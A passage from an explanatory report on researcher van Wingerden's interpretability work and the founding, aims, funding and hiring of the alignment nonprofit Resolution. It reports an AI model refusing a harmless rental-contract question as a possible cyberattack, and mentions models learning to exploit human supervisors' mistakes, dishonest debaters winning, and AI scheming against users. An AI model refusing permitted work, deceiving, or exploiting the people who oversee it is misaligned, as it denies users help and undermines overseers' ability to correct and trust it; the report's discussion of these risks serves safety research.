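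Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in context, using the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, which gave 510 clusters. The clusters reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. An asterisk falls into different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are also in separate clusters. The letters h, u and y share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

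Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members. The researchers also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. They found a match for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. The features came from a larger Pythia model because none were available for the one they had studied, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

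The clusters stayed together when the researchers recomputed the responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched those larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that more dimensions make sampling harder and distances noisier. The runs already took up to five days on 16 to 40 H200 chips, and the 100-billion-parameter scale in the hiring notices was about 70 times the size of the largest model tested.

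Wang and Murfet (2026) ran the method in reverse in *Patterning*, a companion paper that van Wingerden did not co-author. They used susceptibilities to work out which training examples to emphasize, and could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. This is closer to the original hope of intervening while a network's structure forms.

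## Joining the founding team of Resolution, June 2026 onwards

In June 2026 van Wingerden helped launch Sequent, a nonprofit working on the alignment of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Resolution's launch post lists seven founding team members: van Wingerden, Murfet, Hoogland and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Gietelink Oldenziel, who co-founded Timaeus, is not on the list.

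Irving, the scientific head, had been AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for AISI's £30 million Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

The founders used the name Sequent for about two weeks. After the launch, they discovered that a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company with the same name about a month earlier. In the post announcing the change to Resolution, they gave two meanings for the new name. Resolution is a method of generating proofs in logic, and resolution of singularities is a technique that rewrites a shape with singular points in a form without them. Watanabe's theory relies on the second.

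### Van Wingerden's post and the fate of Timaeus

Resolution's announcements do not state van Wingerden's current title or duties. The launch post lists van Wingerden under Timaeus with Hoogland and Cozzi, without giving their roles. Engineering is a natural guess, though unconfirmed, because van Wingerden was last known to be Timaeus's director of engineering and Resolution depends heavily on software. MATS calls Holness-Tofts a co-founder, and the term presumably applies to everyone on the founding team.

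It is also unclear whether Timaeus still operates. The signatories wrote that AISI's alignment team and Timaeus were "joining forces" and that more researchers from both would follow, but they announced neither a merger nor a closure. A job-board page, Simplify's *Resolution*, summarizes the organization as "renamed from Timaeus in October 2026". The page also reprints the July grant announcement with "Timaeus Research Inc." in place of "we", so perhaps Resolution uses Timaeus's legal entity. But the summary is unreliable, because it also dates the launch to May, and the organization was already called Resolution in July.

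### The case for confidence before training

All seven founders signed the launch post. Their names are in alphabetical order, apart from Irving's, so the order doesn't show who contributed what. They expect that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and doubt that the empirical work at AI companies will give anyone good reason to believe, before training it, that it will be safe. They think the companies' methods are mostly reactive, and that these methods work but nobody can explain when they will stop working. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long real-world tasks, where people have much less control.

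Irving went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, though van Wingerden did not take part and may not share every view. Irving mainly worries that all the companies' evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. If a Go program trains only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. A model that becomes too capable for people to supervise could learn to exploit their mistakes in a similar way. Irving also recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After some training on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

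The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable ones should generalize better. Irving accepted that they might, but replied that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. That is weak evidence, because refusing a harmless request is much less dangerous than carrying out a harmful one, and the refusal may have come from a separate filter. The lack of any data from beyond human level is a better argument for caution, although it does not show that theory will do better than experiments.

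One kind of reason the signatories hope for is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once certain quantities, such as training time and the amount of data, are large enough. Write p(T, n) for the chance of unsafe behaviour after training for time T on n examples, and δ for the tolerable level. The guarantee then has the form

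p(T, n) ≤ δ whenever T ≥ T₀ and n ≥ n₀,

for some thresholds T₀ and n₀. A proof of this kind need not reveal how large the thresholds are, and they could be beyond any developer's budget.

Theorists have proved such guarantees for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. The signatories do not expect to do so without simplifying assumptions. They plan to assume that training has certain convenient properties, prove guarantees from those assumptions, and then make real training match them as closely as they can.

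Their example is debate, a form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help supervise AI that people cannot check unaided. Two models argue before a judge, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Irving described how this failed when humans tried it at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither side could find, because the honest debater could only insist that there was one. Irving knows of no good solution and expects the problem to affect other forms of scalable oversight too. It is important to test a theorem's assumptions, since one that assumed an honest debater can always find the flaw could be correct and still not help here.

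### What SLT is meant to contribute

The signatories wrote that SLT might provide "the knobs" but not their settings. It might show when during training an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but cannot show what that behaviour should be. Scalable oversight could help with that, but its designers need to know which rules of thumb a model is likely to learn.

A debate game may have a safe equilibrium, in which both models argue honestly and neither gains by changing strategy, but this is useful only if training reaches it. The signatories hope that learning theory, combined with game theory, can predict which equilibria training will reach.

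So far there is little evidence that researchers can turn such knobs in large models. Wang and Murfet managed it only in a very small one. The launch post credits Timaeus with practical applications at the scale of billions of parameters. Van Wingerden's published work at that scale, on Pythia, measured networks rather than steering them.

### Many bets, one organization

SLT was the centre of Timaeus's programme, but it is one of several approaches at Resolution. The launch post lists five areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments (which estimate a model's behaviour, including rare failures, from its inner workings) and personas (the few dimensions along which a model's character varies). The signatories acknowledge that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, and that all of them could fail, so they propose trying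 many at once.

How much this helps depends on whether the bets would fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of success (invented numbers). If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Now suppose all five can succeed only if AI speeds up the research in time, which has a 50% chance of happening, and that each then has an independent 20% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 34%. Resolution's bets probably share this dependence on AI, and many also rely on results from simplified models carrying over to real ones.

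The signatories reply to part of this. They expect a partial success in one area to fill a gap in another, and think researchers will find such combinations sooner if they work together. If superintelligence is two to three years away, separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months will do so only four to six times. A single organization can also share the cost of security and raise money more easily. To keep the advantages of small teams, research directors will choose their own directions, hire their own staff, and report to Irving.

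Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, doubts that any such organization can succeed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of his debate with Irving that August, Yudkowsky suspected that aligning superintelligence is beyond today's human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the most useful thing Resolution could produce is evidence of how hard alignment is, which is also one of the signatories' aims.

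### Can AI do the research?

The signatories thought AI could now take on much of the work because coding agents had improved quickly since late 2025, which made automated experiments feasible, and because models had begun to do research mathematics. For the mathematics, they cited the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

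They also argued that theory makes automation safer, because researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to catch false progress. Irving added that computers can verify proofs, and that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result.

This argument is strongest for individual steps in a proof. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that these describe a real AI system. The signatories wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that even a formal proof about their "toy" theories would leave some doubt, which experiments could reduce. They also conceded that models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. Mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch, and the signatories are not confident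 that automation will work in time, even if the AI is not scheming against its users. For a detailed discussion, they refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues.

Their remedies are fairly ordinary. Experienced people will guide the research, and Resolution will collect data on their choices so that models can learn from them. A model from one family will check work by a model from another, alongside the usual software tests. At first, people will work back and forth with the models rather than leave them to run alone. Checks between models help only when the models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well make some of the same ones.

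Some of Resolution's researchers have doubts. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen was unsure how much AI would speed up the team's work, and had worried that research on automation might make AI more capable in general. Gillen's best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but the team did not want joining to count as endorsing everything else there. Gillen also thought that most safety research, including the team's own, would probably help little if superintelligence came soon, and generally gave higher priority to delaying it.

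The timetable is tight even by the founders' own account. They hoped to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after the launch, and Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years. Reed suggested that ten years was more plausible, because models would need a lot of data on long, loosely defined tasks. Irving agreed it could take that long and hoped it would.

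### Staying outside the AI companies

Joining an AI company would have given the founders its security, access to its models and a view of how it trains them. They stayed outside partly because they can be louder there if they find only obstacles to alignment ("We might need to yell"). They also believed that safety research at the companies had narrowed to a few mostly empirical bets, and that urgent work there would draw them away from everything else. They expect the same pull at Resolution.

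Irving has already used this freedom, telling 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was "now", or earlier. But Resolution still needs the AI companies, because its plan for automation calls for the strongest models. The signatories acknowledge that companies may be unwilling or unable to share these with outsiders, especially those with poor security. Some of Resolution's future funding could also come from the industry, since its grant announcement anticipates a wave of philanthropy, some from the OpenAI Foundation and some following Anthropic's stock market flotation.

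### Funding and hiring to December 2026

Resolution's only funder for now is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which granted it $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Simplify's copy of the announcement is dated 9 July. The founders had planned to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times more if automation proved effective.

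The base is about 43 times what Timaeus had for 2025, although it presumably covers more than one year. The grant was the funder's largest for AI safety to date, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the full amount is nearly half of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. It had deliberately shortened its investigations and wanted to "bet big from the start" on teams it believed in. The grant is therefore a sign of confidence in the founders, since Resolution did not yet have results of its own to judge.

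Resolution will spend the money on staff and on computing for AI-assisted reasoning and small to medium experiments, with no large training runs. It pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but does not match the equity AI companies offer.

That pay worsens a problem the signatories had raised themselves, which is that Resolution may hire away some of the few alignment researchers experienced enough to found new groups. AISI has already lost its chief scientist and other staff to Resolution, and Irving said that it finds senior researchers much harder to recruit than junior ones. The signatories also did not plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and admitted that this could leave fewer openings for newcomers. In response, they promised to publish openly by default after checking for possible misuse, to share tools where they could, and to urge donors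 to support smaller groups. The grant includes a small budget for passing money on to others, which helps groups that are short of funds but does little for a group that has lost its leading researcher.

Resolution opened its first hiring round when it changed its name. The agent foundations team, which has since joined, consists of Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. It continues theoretical work on how minds reason and act that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first projects concern how minds form concepts, what makes trust and legitimacy possible, and better foundations for game theory. The team will recruit more experienced researchers first and plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, which would ease the signatories' worry about newcomers. In November, Simplify listed five open jobs at Resolution.
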